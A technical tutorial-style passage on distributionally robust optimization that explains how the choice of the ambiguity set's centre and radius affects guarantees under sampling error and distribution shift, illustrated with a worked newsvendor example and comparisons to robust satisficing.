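# Choosing the centre of a distributionally robust ambiguity set: fixed and adaptive reference distributions

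## Ambiguity sets, their centre and their radius

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when outcomes depend on chance and the exact probabilities are unknown. The decision-maker specifies a set of plausible probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. Operations researchers apply DRO to inventories, investment portfolios and power systems, and statisticians use it to fit predictive models.

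Herbert Scarf was arguably the first to take this approach, according to Rahimian and Mehrotra's *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019). His 1958 work considered a seller who must order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Most of the later literature builds the ambiguity set as a ball containing every distribution within a chosen distance of one reference distribution, as Blanchet, Li and colleagues observe in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024). The reference distribution, which many papers call the nominal distribution, is the centre of the set, and the chosen distance is its radius.

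### A newsvendor with two demand distributions

Scarf's problem, the newsvendor problem, is small enough to work through by hand. A shopkeeper orders $x$ units of a perishable good each morning, before she knows the day's demand $Z$. Every unsold unit costs her 1 and every missed sale costs her 3, so her loss for the day is

$$\ell(x,Z)=\max\{x-Z,\;3(Z-x)\}.$$

If she knew the distribution of demand, her best order would be its 75th percentile. One more unit on the shelf costs 1 if demand falls short of it and saves 3 if demand reaches it. She should add units until the expected cost equals the expected saving, which happens when demand is three times as likely to fall short of the last unit as to reach it.

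Her sales records, which are all she sees, come from a source distribution that is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Demand on the days she is ordering for follows a target distribution, which is normal with the same standard deviation and a mean of 106. A difference between the source and target distributions is called a distribution shift. The best order is the 75th percentile of demand, which for a normal distribution lies 0.674 standard deviations above the mean. This is about 106.7 for the source and about 112.7 for the target. Each order has an expected loss of about 12.7 a day under its own distribution.

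### From the average loss to the worst case

The obvious course is to pick the order that would have done best on past days. With $N$ recorded demands $z_1,\dots,z_N$, she minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(x,z_i).$$

Operations researchers call this sample average approximation, and machine-learning researchers call it empirical risk minimization. It treats the empirical distribution, which gives each recorded day probability $1/N$, as if it were the true distribution.

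Suppose she has four days on record, with demands of 92, 97, 103 and 108. Any order from 103 to 108 has the lowest average loss on those days, which is 8. On new days from the same source distribution, the expected loss of such an order is between 12.7 and 13.7. Part of that gap comes from the particular sample, but the minimized loss is also too low on average over many samples, because the minimization favours whichever order happens to suit the days on record. In *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) describe this effect, usually called the optimizer's curse, and liken it to overfitting in statistics.

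DRO replaces the single estimated distribution with a ball around it:

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(x,Z)],\qquad \mathcal P=\{Q:\;D(Q,\hat P)\le r\}.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the centre, $D$ is a measure of distance between distributions and $r$ is the radius. One can read the formula as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and an adversary then picks the most damaging distribution in the ball. The centre is often the empirical distribution, but *Distributionally Robust Learning* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020) also mentions kernel density estimates, which spread each observation into a small smooth bump. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) allows any distribution, including a normal distribution.

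The decision-maker's guarantee depends on containment, meaning that the target distribution lies inside the ambiguity set. Under containment, the worst-case expected loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss of the chosen decision. This bound is the certified value, and the amount by which it exceeds the true expected loss is its conservatism. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn want a set large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence and small enough to exclude pathological ones. These goals conflict, and how strongly they conflict depends on the location of the centre.

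Ambiguity sets that restrict moments instead of distances also have centres. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a widely used set in which the mean must lie in an ellipsoid around an estimated mean and the spread is at most a multiple of an estimated covariance matrix. Blanchet and colleagues object that such a set contains distributions of very different shapes even when its tolerances are close to zero.

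### Two ways to measure distance

For example, the centre might give demands of 100 and 120 probability 0.5 each, while a distribution $Q$ gives them probabilities 0.3 and 0.7.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of moving probability mass so as to turn one distribution into the other. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand and a plan for reshaping the first into the second. In its simplest version, with the cost equal to the distance moved,

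$$W_1(Q,\hat P)=\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_\gamma\,|Z-\hat Z|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all joint distributions of $Z$ and $\hat Z$ whose separate distributions are $Q$ and $\hat P$. In the example, 0.2 of the mass has to travel from 100 to 120, a distance of 20, so $W_1=0.2\times 20=4$. The result is in units of demand.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence works with ratios of probabilities. For distributions on finitely many outcomes,

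$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)=\sum_j q_j\,\ln\frac{q_j}{\hat p_j}.$$

In the example, the divergence is $0.3\ln(0.3/0.5)+0.7\ln(0.7/0.5)\approx 0.082$. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.087, so the divergence is not symmetric and, strictly speaking, not a distance. It is one of the φ-divergences, which have the form $\sum_j \hat p_j\,\phi(q_j/\hat p_j)$, where $\phi$ is convex and $\phi(1)=0$.

If the higher demand is 200 instead of 120, the Wasserstein distance rises from 4 to 20, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence stays at 0.082 because it does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. Gao and Kleywegt give an example in which the centre of the ambiguity set is the histogram of grey levels in a low-contrast copy of a photograph. The histogram of the true photograph has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 5.05 from this centre, while that of a version too dark to show much detail has a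 divergence of only 2.33. Any Kullback-Leibler ball large enough to contain the true histogram therefore also contains the dark one. In Wasserstein distance, the true histogram is closer to the centre, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

This example favours the Wasserstein distance because the faulty camera had shifted the grey levels, an error that can be described as moving mass. A φ-divergence is a natural choice when the possible outcomes are correct and only their frequencies are in doubt. Blanchet and colleagues describe its adversary as reweighting the recorded observations within a budget.

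For the newsvendor, the Wasserstein distance between the source and the target is 6, because the optimal transport plan shifts the whole curve by 6 units. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is 0.18.

The radius limits how far the adversary can move the distribution from the centre. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes for a Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution. At radius zero, the ball contains only the centre, and DRO becomes sample average approximation. Once the radius reaches the largest distance between any two possible outcomes, the probabilities no longer matter, and the problem becomes classical robust optimization, which guards against the single worst outcome. If the shopkeeper takes 60 and 140 as the limits of possible demand, this happens at a radius of 80. She then orders 120, and her worst-case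 loss is 60, which occurs at a demand of either 60 or 140.

Without a ceiling on demand something odd happens. Kuhn and colleagues give an upper bound for the simple Wasserstein ball: the worst-case expected loss is at most the expected loss under the centre plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. For the newsvendor the steepest slope is 3, and the bound is exact, because the adversary can send a sliver of probability to enormous demands where each further unit adds 3 to the loss. The certified value of any order is therefore its expected loss under the centre plus $3r$. That extra term is the same for every order. With the source distribution as the centre, the shopkeeper orders 106.7 at a radius of 1 and still orders 106.7 at a radius of 10; only the certified value changes, from about 15.7 to about 42.7. In this version of the problem, nothing but a different centre can change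 the order. (A Kullback-Leibler ball behaves differently. Its adversary gives more weight to the costly high-demand days, and the order rises.)

### Outcomes to which the centre gives no probability

The Kullback-Leibler formula makes the choice of centre important. If the centre gives an outcome probability zero and $Q$ gives it positive probability, the ratio $q_j/\hat p_j$ is infinite, and so is the divergence. Every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball, however large the radius, must therefore be absolutely continuous with respect to the centre, meaning that it gives probability zero to every outcome that has probability zero under the centre.

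Moving 0.05 of the mass of the earlier two-point centre from 120 to 125 gives a distribution at a Wasserstein distance of $0.05\times 5=0.25$ from the centre. A Wasserstein ball of radius 1 therefore contains the new distribution, but no Kullback-Leibler ball around the same centre does.

This restriction is severe when the centre is the empirical distribution. A Kullback-Leibler ball around the shopkeeper's four recorded days contains no distribution under which demand can exceed 108, but under the target distribution demand exceeds 108 on about 42% of days. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn make the general point that if the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback-Leibler ball around the empirical distribution contains it with probability zero, whereas a Wasserstein ball of suitable radius contains it with high confidence.

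Some φ-divergences do admit new outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues trace the exclusion to functions $\phi$ that grow faster than linearly. The $\phi$ of the total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event) does not grow that fast, and neither does that of the likelihood divergence, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with its arguments swapped. But under both, moving mass to a new outcome adds the same amount however extreme the outcome is, as Gao and Kleywegt point out for the likelihood divergence. Moving that 0.05 from 120 to 125 gives a likelihood divergence of 0.053, and so does moving it to 10,000. The Wasserstein distance for the second move is 494.

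The exclusion also depends as much on the centre as on the divergence. If a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 replaces the four recorded days as the centre, a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.2 contains the target. Chen and Paschalidis cite work that uses kernel density estimates as centres for continuous distributions.

A guarantee can also hold without the ambiguity set containing the true distribution. Kuhn and colleagues report a result by Lam on likelihood balls around the empirical distribution. When the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, the worst-case expected loss gives, for large samples, the least conservative upper confidence bound on the true expected loss. But such a ball never contains a continuous true distribution, because a continuous distribution gives each recorded value probability zero. The support problem is therefore less serious than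 it first appears when the records come from the distribution that matters, but it does harm when demand moves to levels the records never reached, because the worst-case expected loss then leaves out what happens at those levels.

### Sampling error and distribution shift

That last contrast points to two separate reasons for having a ball at all, and Blanchet and colleagues keep them apart. One is sampling error: the centre comes from a finite number of observations and so differs from the source distribution. The other is distribution shift, where the source differs from the target. (They set both apart from contaminated data, where the errors enter before anyone decides anything and call for a different remedy.)

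More data reduce only the first. The average of the shopkeeper's records has a standard error of 5 units after four days and half a unit after four hundred. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore shrink the radius of their Wasserstein ball as the sample grows, while holding its confidence level constant. But their guarantee concerns the distribution that generated the data. After ten thousand days, the shopkeeper would know that distribution almost perfectly, but the centre of her ball would still be 6 units from the target and its radius would be very small.

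The tutorial *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) lists several causes of shift, including a move to a new region, season or market, and agents reacting to one another in ways that shape the distribution. It also includes tasks such as stress tests, where the decision-maker wants scenarios worse than any in the historical record rather than an accurate estimate of tomorrow's demand.

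A larger radius can absorb a shift, and sometimes that is the best option available. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares DRO with robust satisficing, a related method that fixes an acceptable loss and then limits how fast the loss can exceed it as the distribution moves away from the centre. When the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, the paper's error bounds favour DRO, because the radius can encode the known size directly. This is the shopkeeper's situation if she has heard only that demand will change by about 6 units. If she also learns that demand will rise, a ball around the old centre still includes distributions in which demand falls, so moving the centre becomes more attractive than enlarging the radius.

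### Fixed and adaptive centres

The decision-maker sets a fixed centre once, from a model or a past data set, and does not change it when other data arrive. She re-estimates, reweights or corrects an adaptive centre using newer data, outcomes held back from the first estimate, or data from other sources. A fixed centre can be entirely data-driven, such as an empirical distribution computed in January and kept all year.

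*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proposes DT-DRO, an adaptive construction that uses diagnostic information about the original ambiguity set to move the outcomes. The transported set is equivalent to one with a transported centre and a new transport cost. The aim is to avoid an unnecessarily large radius. A set that is poorly aligned with the real uncertainty may need a larger radius to cover the true distribution, and the extra radius also takes in distributions that do not need to be guarded against.

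The distinction between fixed and adaptive centres is harder to apply to a shopkeeper who recomputes the empirical distribution on the first of every month. The centre does not change within a month, so each morning's order solves a DRO problem with a fixed centre, and any guarantee for that order depends on how the centre relates to that month's demand. Over the year, the sequence of centres is adaptive, because new data are added to the old or replace them. Both descriptions are correct because the label applies to a centre over a stated period. Anyone comparing fixed and adaptive centres therefore has to state the period. Over the year, the monthly centre is adaptive compared with one left unchanged since January, but within any month it is fixed compared with one updated after each day's sales.

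## How far the centre lies from the target, and what that does to the guarantee

While a centre stays in place, the guarantee for each decision depends on how far the centre is from the target distribution. When the loss changes gradually with the outcome, a short calculation converts this distance into units of loss.

### The certificate inequality

A loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the outcome by one unit never changes the loss by more than $L$. For the newsvendor $L=3$, the cost of a missed sale. Take any two distributions $Q$ and $P$ and the cheapest plan for moving the mass of one onto the other. Mass that travels a distance $s$ changes the loss by at most $Ls$, so

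$$\big|\mathbb E_Q[\ell(x,Z)]-\mathbb E_P[\ell(x,Z)]\big|\le L\,W_1(Q,P).$$

Now let $P_T$ be the target, $d=W_1(\hat P,P_T)$ its distance from the centre, and $V_r(x)$ the certified value of decision $x$ at radius $r$. If $r\ge d$, the ball contains the target, so $V_r(x)$ is at least the true expected loss. In the other direction, no distribution in the ball has an expected loss more than $Lr$ above the centre's, and the centre's is at most $Ld$ above the target's. Together,

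$$0\;\le\;V_r(x)-\mathbb E_{P_T}[\ell(x,Z)]\;\le\;L(r+d)\qquad\text{if } r\ge d.$$

The quantity in the middle is the conservatism. The inequality holds for every decision, including the one that DRO selects, even though the same data produced both that decision and the ball. It also limits regret to $L(r+d)$, because the selected decision has the lowest certified value, and the certified value of the best decision for the target exceeds that decision's true loss by at most $L(r+d)$. The distance $d$ from the target enters this bound directly and also sets the smallest radius $r$ for which the ball contains the target.

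For the shopkeeper, the source distribution lies 6 units from the target. If she centres the ball on the source and sets the radius to 6, her order of 106.7 has a certified value of $12.7+3\times6=30.7$. Its true expected cost is 15.3, so the conservatism is 15.4, well under the limit of $3\times(6+6)=36$. The conservatism would reach that limit if the centre lay 6 units above the target instead of below it and a supplier could deliver only 60 units. She would then run short practically every day, so her expected cost would be 18 higher under the centre than under the target, and the worst case in the ball would add another 18.

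The derivation does not require the centre to be an empirical distribution. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Guo (2026) proves the corresponding guarantee for a centre from any predictive model. If the radius covers the model's error with probability at least $1-\beta$, the certified value bounds the true expected loss with at least that probability.

### Estimation error and shift

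The triangle inequality splits the distance into two parts. For a centre estimated from source data, with $P_S$ the source distribution,

$$W_1(\hat P,P_T)\;\le\;\underbrace{W_1(\hat P,P_S)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{W_1(P_S,P_T)}_{\text{shift}}.$$

More source data reduce only the estimation error. The two parts can also offset each other. For example, if the shopkeeper's old records happen to average 103, her centre is 3 units closer to the target.

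An adaptive centre that uses only new observations from the target has no bias from shift, but having fewer observations increases its estimation error. Many adaptive centres fall between these cases and keep some bias. If the shopkeeper averages her new estimate of mean demand with the old figure of 100, she halves the sampling error, but the centre settles at 103 however much new data she collects. *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a centre that pools several differing sources. The pooled centre stays a fixed distance from the average distribution the paper aims to cover, so the radius needed for containment never falls to zero.

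### When the radius leaves the decision unchanged

The $3r$ that a Wasserstein-1 ball adds to the cost of every order when demand is unlimited follows from a dual formula, which Gao and Kleywegt prove for any centre:

$$V_r(x)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb E_{\hat P}\Big[\sup_{z}\big(\ell(x,z)-\lambda\,|z-\hat Z|\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the adversary's penalty per unit of movement. If $\lambda < 3$, the adversary can gain without limit by raising demand, since each extra unit adds 3 to the loss. At $\lambda = 3$ no movement gives a net gain, so the supremum equals the loss at the centre's own outcome and the formula gives $\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\ell(x,\hat Z)]+3r$. The radius term $3r$ does not depend on the order $x$.

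On target days, the order of 106.7 based on the source centre costs 15.3 on average, compared with 12.7 for the best order. The shopkeeper therefore pays about 2.5 a day more than necessary, whatever the radius.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn state that this happens for a Wasserstein-1 ball when the loss is convex in the outcome, the outcome can take any value, and the steepest slope of the loss is the same for every decision. DRO then has the same solutions as sample average approximation. They suggest that this could explain why sample average approximation does surprisingly well on new data in such problems. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021), which studies how sample average approximation performs on the newsvendor problem at different data sizes, notes the same equivalence in passing. Guo extends the underlying formula to discrete centres with unequal weights, so reweighting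 the records can change the order of the decisions, but enlarging the ball around the reweighted records still cannot.

### When it changes the decision

The radius begins to matter once any of these conditions fails. In the portfolio problem of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, an investor divides her capital among several assets to minimize a mixture of her average loss and the average of her worst losses. The slope of this objective in the returns depends on her decision, because it is proportional to the length of the vector of portfolio weights. With two assets, the Euclidean length is 1 if she puts everything in one asset and 0.71 if she splits her capital evenly. A larger radius therefore favours spreading the money, and the best portfolio approaches equal weights as the radius grows without limit. In that limit, the location of the centre no longer influences the decision.

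The worst-case mean also depends on which values the outcome can take. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives a simple case. If the outcome can be any real number, the worst-case mean exceeds the centre's mean by exactly the radius. For a yes-or-no outcome, the worst-case mean cannot exceed 1, so a centre mean of 0.7 and a radius of 0.5 give 1 instead of 1.2.

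In the newsvendor problem, limits on demand can make the best order jump as the radius grows. Suppose again that demand stays between 60 and 140, with the source as the centre. The adversary still gains 3 for each unit of movement as long as he raises demand on days when she is already short. These are a quarter of all days, and moving demand to 140 on all of them uses a radius of about 6.8. Up to that radius, the best order remains 106.7. Just beyond it, the adversary also has to change demand on days with unsold stock, and the best order jumps to about 123. The increase is in the right direction but far too large, because an order of 123 costs about 18.0 on target days, compared with 15.3 for an order of 106.7.

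A different transport cost changes the decision more smoothly. The type-2 Wasserstein distance is the square root of the least average *squared* distance moved, so long journeys become expensive. Working through the dual formula with squared distances gives

$$x=106.7+\frac{r}{\sqrt3},\qquad V_r(x)=12.7+\sqrt3\,r .$$

The adversary now raises demand by $\sqrt3\,r$ on the quarter of days with the highest demand and lowers it by $r/\sqrt3$ on the rest. The target is the source curve moved sideways, so it again lies exactly 6 units away. At a radius of 6 she orders 110.2, with a certified value of 23.1 and a true cost of 13.1. Both the order and the guarantee are better than those from the Wasserstein-1 ball, even though the centre has not moved.

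But the improvement depends on demand shifting in the direction that costs her more. If demand had fallen by 6 instead, the order of 110.2 would cost 17.1 a day, compared with 14.7 for the unchanged order of 106.7.

The adversary's preferred direction depends on how the problem is written. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) considers a newsvendor who maximizes profit. With a type-2 ball of radius 10 and a sample of 1,000 points, the order falls from 116.60 to 111.54, because low demand reduces profit while extra demand that she cannot serve does no harm. *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls* (2025) also finds that, for a newsvendor with a single recorded demand, the order under the type-2 ball falls as the radius grows and eventually approaches zero.

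### The break-even between an old centre and a new one

Suppose the shopkeeper knows that demand on target days is normal with standard deviation 10, and must estimate only its mean. After $n$ target days, the sample mean lies within $1.96\times10/\sqrt n=19.6/\sqrt n$ of the true mean with probability 95%. The Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation is the distance between their means, so a ball of radius $19.6/\sqrt n$ around the estimated distribution also contains the target distribution with probability 95%.

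The source centre needs a radius of 6. The new centre needs a radius of $19.6/\sqrt n$, which is smaller than 6 once $n$ reaches 11. The table gives the certified values for a Wasserstein-1 ball with unlimited demand. The true costs of the new centres are averages over the samples she might draw.

| Centre | Radius | Certified value | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source distribution | 6.0 | 30.7 | 15.3 |
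| 2 target days | 13.9 | 54.3 | 15.7 |
| 3 target days | 11.3 | 46.7 | 14.7 |
| 11 target days | 5.9 | 30.4 | 13.3 |
| 100 target days | 2.0 | 18.6 | 12.8 |

The new centre gives a cheaper order on average from 3 days on, but a better guarantee only from 11 days on. The guarantee takes longer to improve because it has to allow for unlucky samples, while the average cost also counts the lucky ones. A shopkeeper who wants to lower her average cost should therefore switch much sooner than one who has to certify her costs.

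The 11 days also depend on the size of the shift and the confidence level. If demand had shifted by only 2 units, the new centre would need 97 days to justify a smaller radius. With the original shift of 6 units but 99% confidence, it would need 19 days. The comparison favours the old centre by assuming that she knows the size of the shift. She cannot learn this from her source records, and without it she has no valid radius for the old centre.

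Knowing the shape and spread of demand gives her new centre an advantage. Guo proves that if one centre is at least as close to the target as another for every possible data set, it needs no larger a radius at any confidence level. Her fitted normal distribution meets this condition when compared with the empirical distribution of the same days. The two have the same mean, and any distribution's distance from the target is at least the difference between their means. For the fitted normal, the distance is exactly that difference. Without such knowledge, a learned centre has no automatic advantage. In Guo's experiments on newsvendor problems, portfolios and financial data, learned and calibrated sets can be more reliable but do not consistently have smaller radii or lead to better decisions.

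### A valid bound without containment

Guo says the key requirement for an ambiguity set is that it contain the true distribution with the desired probability. This is sufficient for a valid bound but not necessary. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that the certified value can remain above the best achievable cost even when the ball does not contain the true distribution, which they give as one reason why radii from theory tend to be larger than necessary.

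With the source as the centre, the shopkeeper's order of 106.7 has a certified value of $12.7+3r$ and a true cost of 15.3. The bound is therefore valid from a radius of about 0.85, but the ambiguity set contains the target only once the radius reaches 6. The radii differ so much because the adversary adds 3 to the cost per unit of movement, while the real shift adds much less. The real shift raises demand every day, including days when she has stock left over and higher demand saves her money.

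If the centre overstates the expected cost of every order, the guarantee holds even at radius zero. Suppose she has the correct mean of 106 but takes the standard deviation to be 12 instead of 10. Because her loss is convex, spreading demand out around the same mean raises the expected cost of every order. At radius zero she orders 114.1 with a certified value of 15.3, and her true expected cost is 12.8. The ball contains only the centre and not the target, but the bound is still valid for any order she might place.

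A radius of 0.85 around the source centre does not give a valid bound for every order. It was enough for the order of 106.7 only because of where that order happened to lie. If a supplier can deliver only 90 units, her expected cost is 33.3 under the source and 48.9 under the target, and a valid bound requires a radius of about 5.2. A ball that contains the target protects her whatever she decides, and she does not have to know in advance how the target differs from the centre. To rely on a smaller ball, she needs some reason to believe that the centre's error will not invalidate the bound for her particular decision.

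The stated probability that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution can be wrong. In *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, Ma, Leung and colleagues (2020) describe a standard way to set the radius of a φ-divergence ball. It assumes that the true distribution and the centre belong to the same parametric family, such as the normal distributions. For a large sample of size $N$, the divergence between them, multiplied by $2N/\phi''(1)$, then follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a radius for any confidence level. They consider the assumption too strong for financial data and warn that a wrong guess of the centre may make the confidence level meaningless.

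For example, suppose the shopkeeper assumes a standard deviation of 10 when it is really 20. After 100 target days, the chi-squared rule gives her a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.019 at 95% confidence. The target's divergence from her centre is at least 0.81, so the ball cannot contain the target. The Wasserstein ball also excludes it, with a radius of 1.96 and a distance of at least 8.0. Even if her estimate of the mean is exact, her order has a certified value of 18.6 and a true cost of 27.0. Further observations lower the certified value towards 12.7 but do not change the true cost, because refitting the mean does not correct the spread.

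### A cost target in place of a radius

Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, argue that a radius is hard for a decision-maker to interpret. The theoretical formulas for it are loose, and choosing it by cross-validation (testing candidate values on data held back from the fit) takes more data than many problems offer. They keep the centre and replace the radius with a cost target $\tau$, which must be at least the lowest expected loss under the centre. The model then solves

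$$\min_{x,\;k\ge0}\;k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb E_Q[\ell(x,Z)]\le\tau+k\,D(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{for every }Q.$$

The fragility $k$ measures how fast the expected loss can rise above the target $\tau$ as the distribution moves away from the centre. It covers every distribution, not only those in a protected set. The decision-maker can express $\tau$ in money, for instance as 10% above the lowest cost under the centre. In numerical studies of a portfolio problem and a lot-sizing problem (deciding how much stock to place in a network of stores), this method's solutions did better than those of DRO on a range of out-of-sample measures.

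The guarantee still depends on the centre when the radius is removed. The constraint also applies to the target distribution, so the true expected loss is at most $\tau+kd$, where $d$ is the same distance as before. In the shopkeeper's problem with unlimited demand and the Wasserstein-1 distance, the model also fails to determine a single order. When demand is very high, each further unit adds 3 to her cost whatever she has ordered, so $k$ is 3 for every order that meets the cost target under the centre. With the source as the centre and a cost target of 15, all orders from about 101 to 113 are equally good by the model's criterion, including 112.7, the best order for the target distribution.

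### What the theory proves about loss on the target

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* bounds the regret on the target for decisions trained on source data. Leaving out the sampling error and the difference between the lowest achievable losses under source and target, which appear in all three bounds, what remains is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{sample average approximation:}&\quad L\,W_1(P_S,P_T)\\
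\text{DRO:}&\quad L\min_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P_S)\le r}W_1(Q,P_T)\;+\;\Lambda_r\\
\text{robust satisficing:}&\quad k\,W_1(P_S,P_T)\;+\;\epsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

DRO replaces the distance to the source with the distance to the nearest point of the ball, and adds a penalty $\Lambda_r$, the amount by which the worst-case loss of the source-optimal decision exceeds its loss under the source. Robust satisficing keeps the full distance but multiplies it by the fragility, which is never larger than $L$. Its penalty $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the cost target exceeds the lowest empirical loss. The sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ however many uncertain quantities the problem has, whereas the bound in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) converges more slowly as their number grows.

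These are upper limits on regret, so a smaller bound for one method does not prove that its regret is smaller. In the shopkeeper's problem, the bound for sample average approximation is $3\times6=18$, but the actual regret is about 2.5. The DRO bound for a radius $r$ up to 6 is $3(6-r)+3r$, which is also 18 whatever the value of $r$, as one would expect when the radius does not change the shopkeeper's order.

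An example in the paper shows the difference between the methods more clearly. The loss is $|1-xz|$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, and every source outcome is $z=1$. Sample average approximation chooses $x=1$, and so does DRO for any radius below 1. Robust satisficing with $\epsilon=0.6$ chooses $x=0.4$. If the target outcome is 3, the loss is 2 for $x=1$ and 0.2 for $x=0.4$. If the outcome stays at 1, the losses are 0 and 0.6. Robust satisficing therefore protects against a large shift but performs worse when there is none.

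The comparison between the two robust methods therefore depends on what the decision-maker knows about the shift. If she knows its size and sets the radius accordingly, the distance term in the DRO bound vanishes, but the corresponding term for robust satisficing does not, and the two penalties are equal up to sampling error. If she knows the direction but has to guess the size, the bounds favour robust satisficing when her guess is far too low, at most $1-k/L$ times the true distance. The theory does not settle which method is better when the guess is correct or too high.

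The simulations use a newsvendor with two products, whose shortage costs are 3 and 5. Because an unrestricted Wasserstein-1 ball would leave the orders unchanged, the DRO adversary may choose only normal distributions with the original covariance. This restriction is strong. For the single-product shopkeeper at a radius of 6, it changes the order from 106.7 to 107.1 and the certified value from 30.7 to 14.9. The restriction is valid only if demand keeps its shape.

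Across 500 random directions of shift, with the size of the shift known, DRO had lower losses than robust satisficing overall, and robust satisficing did worse than sample average approximation. DRO's advantage varied with the direction. DRO ordered more of the product with the higher shortage cost, which helped when demand for that product rose and could hurt when demand for the other product rose.

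The lot-sizing test had ten stores and a true shift of 4 in a known upward direction. When the guessed shift was far too small, robust satisficing cost less than DRO. When the guess was too large, the result depended on how the price of initial stock compared with the emergency-order price of 30 per unit. At an initial price of 5, DRO led to far too much initial stock and did worse than both alternatives, but at 20 it could cost less than robust satisficing.

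In the newsvendor simulations, all three methods keep their centre at the source estimate, even when the direction of the shift is known. They use the guessed target distribution only to set the radius or the cost target. A shopkeeper who knows that demand will rise could also move the centre by the amount she guesses. If she guesses 2 units, a third of the true shift, she orders 108.7 and pays 13.8 a day on average, compared with 15.3 if she leaves the centre at the source. If she guesses 12, twice the true shift, she orders 118.7 and pays 14.7. Moving the centre costs her more than leaving it at the source only if her guess exceeds about 12.9.

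## Centres estimated from one data set

Before the shopkeeper can move a centre, she has to build one from her records. This could be the empirical distribution, a fitted model such as a normal distribution, or a Bayesian average over many possible models. To compare these on sampling error alone, suppose for now that the demand distribution has not shifted, so demand on the days she orders for is still normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10.

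### The empirical distribution in many dimensions

A ball around the empirical distribution needs a radius that covers the distance to the distribution behind the records. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take this radius from a concentration bound, which limits the probability that the distance is large. They assume independent records and light tails, meaning that $\mathbb E[\exp(\|Z\|^a)]$ is finite for some $a>1$. Normal distributions satisfy this, and so does any distribution with bounded outcomes. For $N$ records of $m$ uncertain quantities, with $m\neq2$, and for $r\le1$,

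$$\Pr\{W_1(P_S,\hat P)\ge r\}\;\le\;c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2\,N\,r^{\max\{m,2\}}\big),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $m$ and the tails. (The case $m=2$ has a similar but messier bound.) Setting the right-hand side equal to $\beta$ gives a radius that achieves containment with probability at least $1-\beta$. Once $N$ is large enough for this radius to be below 1, it is

$$r_N(\beta)=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max\{m,2\}}.$$

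Having a hundred times as many records reduces the radius by 90% with one product, but by only 37% with ten.

The radius shrinks slowly in high dimensions because turning a continuous distribution into the empirical one means moving all its probability to recorded points, and the nearest recorded point is far away. A thousand records can lie very close together along one axis, but in ten dimensions they are only about enough for a grid with two points along each axis. The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) calls this curse of dimensionality fundamental and the rate essentially optimal, so a better proof would not make the radius shrink much faster.

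For practical use, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping (resampling the records) instead of using the formula. The constants in the known proof make the ball larger than containment requires, and the formula gives the same radius whatever values the records contain.

### Smaller radii without containment

The curse applies to containment, which protects every decision under every loss with a limited slope. A bound for a single order is much easier to obtain. At an order of 106.7, the shopkeeper's daily loss has a standard deviation of about 10.2. After 100 days, the average recorded loss has a standard error of about 1.0, so adding 1.7 to it gives an upper bound on the true expected loss with roughly 95% probability. A Wasserstein-1 ball of radius $r$ adds $3r$ to the average, so a radius of about 0.56 is enough.

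If she stocks ten such products with independent demands, and the distance adds up the movements of all ten, the same calculation gives a radius of about 1.8. That radius still falls as $1/\sqrt N$, because the standard error of an average falls at that rate no matter how many quantities enter the loss.

But she chooses her order after looking at the records, which exposes her to the optimizer's curse, so the bound has to hold for every order she might choose. In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gao (2020) gives what he believes is the first finite-sample guarantee of this kind for general losses that avoids the curse of dimensionality. In his analysis, a well-chosen radius balances the average recorded loss against the variation of the loss, measured by its Lipschitz constant or gradient.

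The price is a dependence on the set of available decisions. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, summarize the bounds from this line of work. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

$$L^*\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathcal H}}{N}},$$

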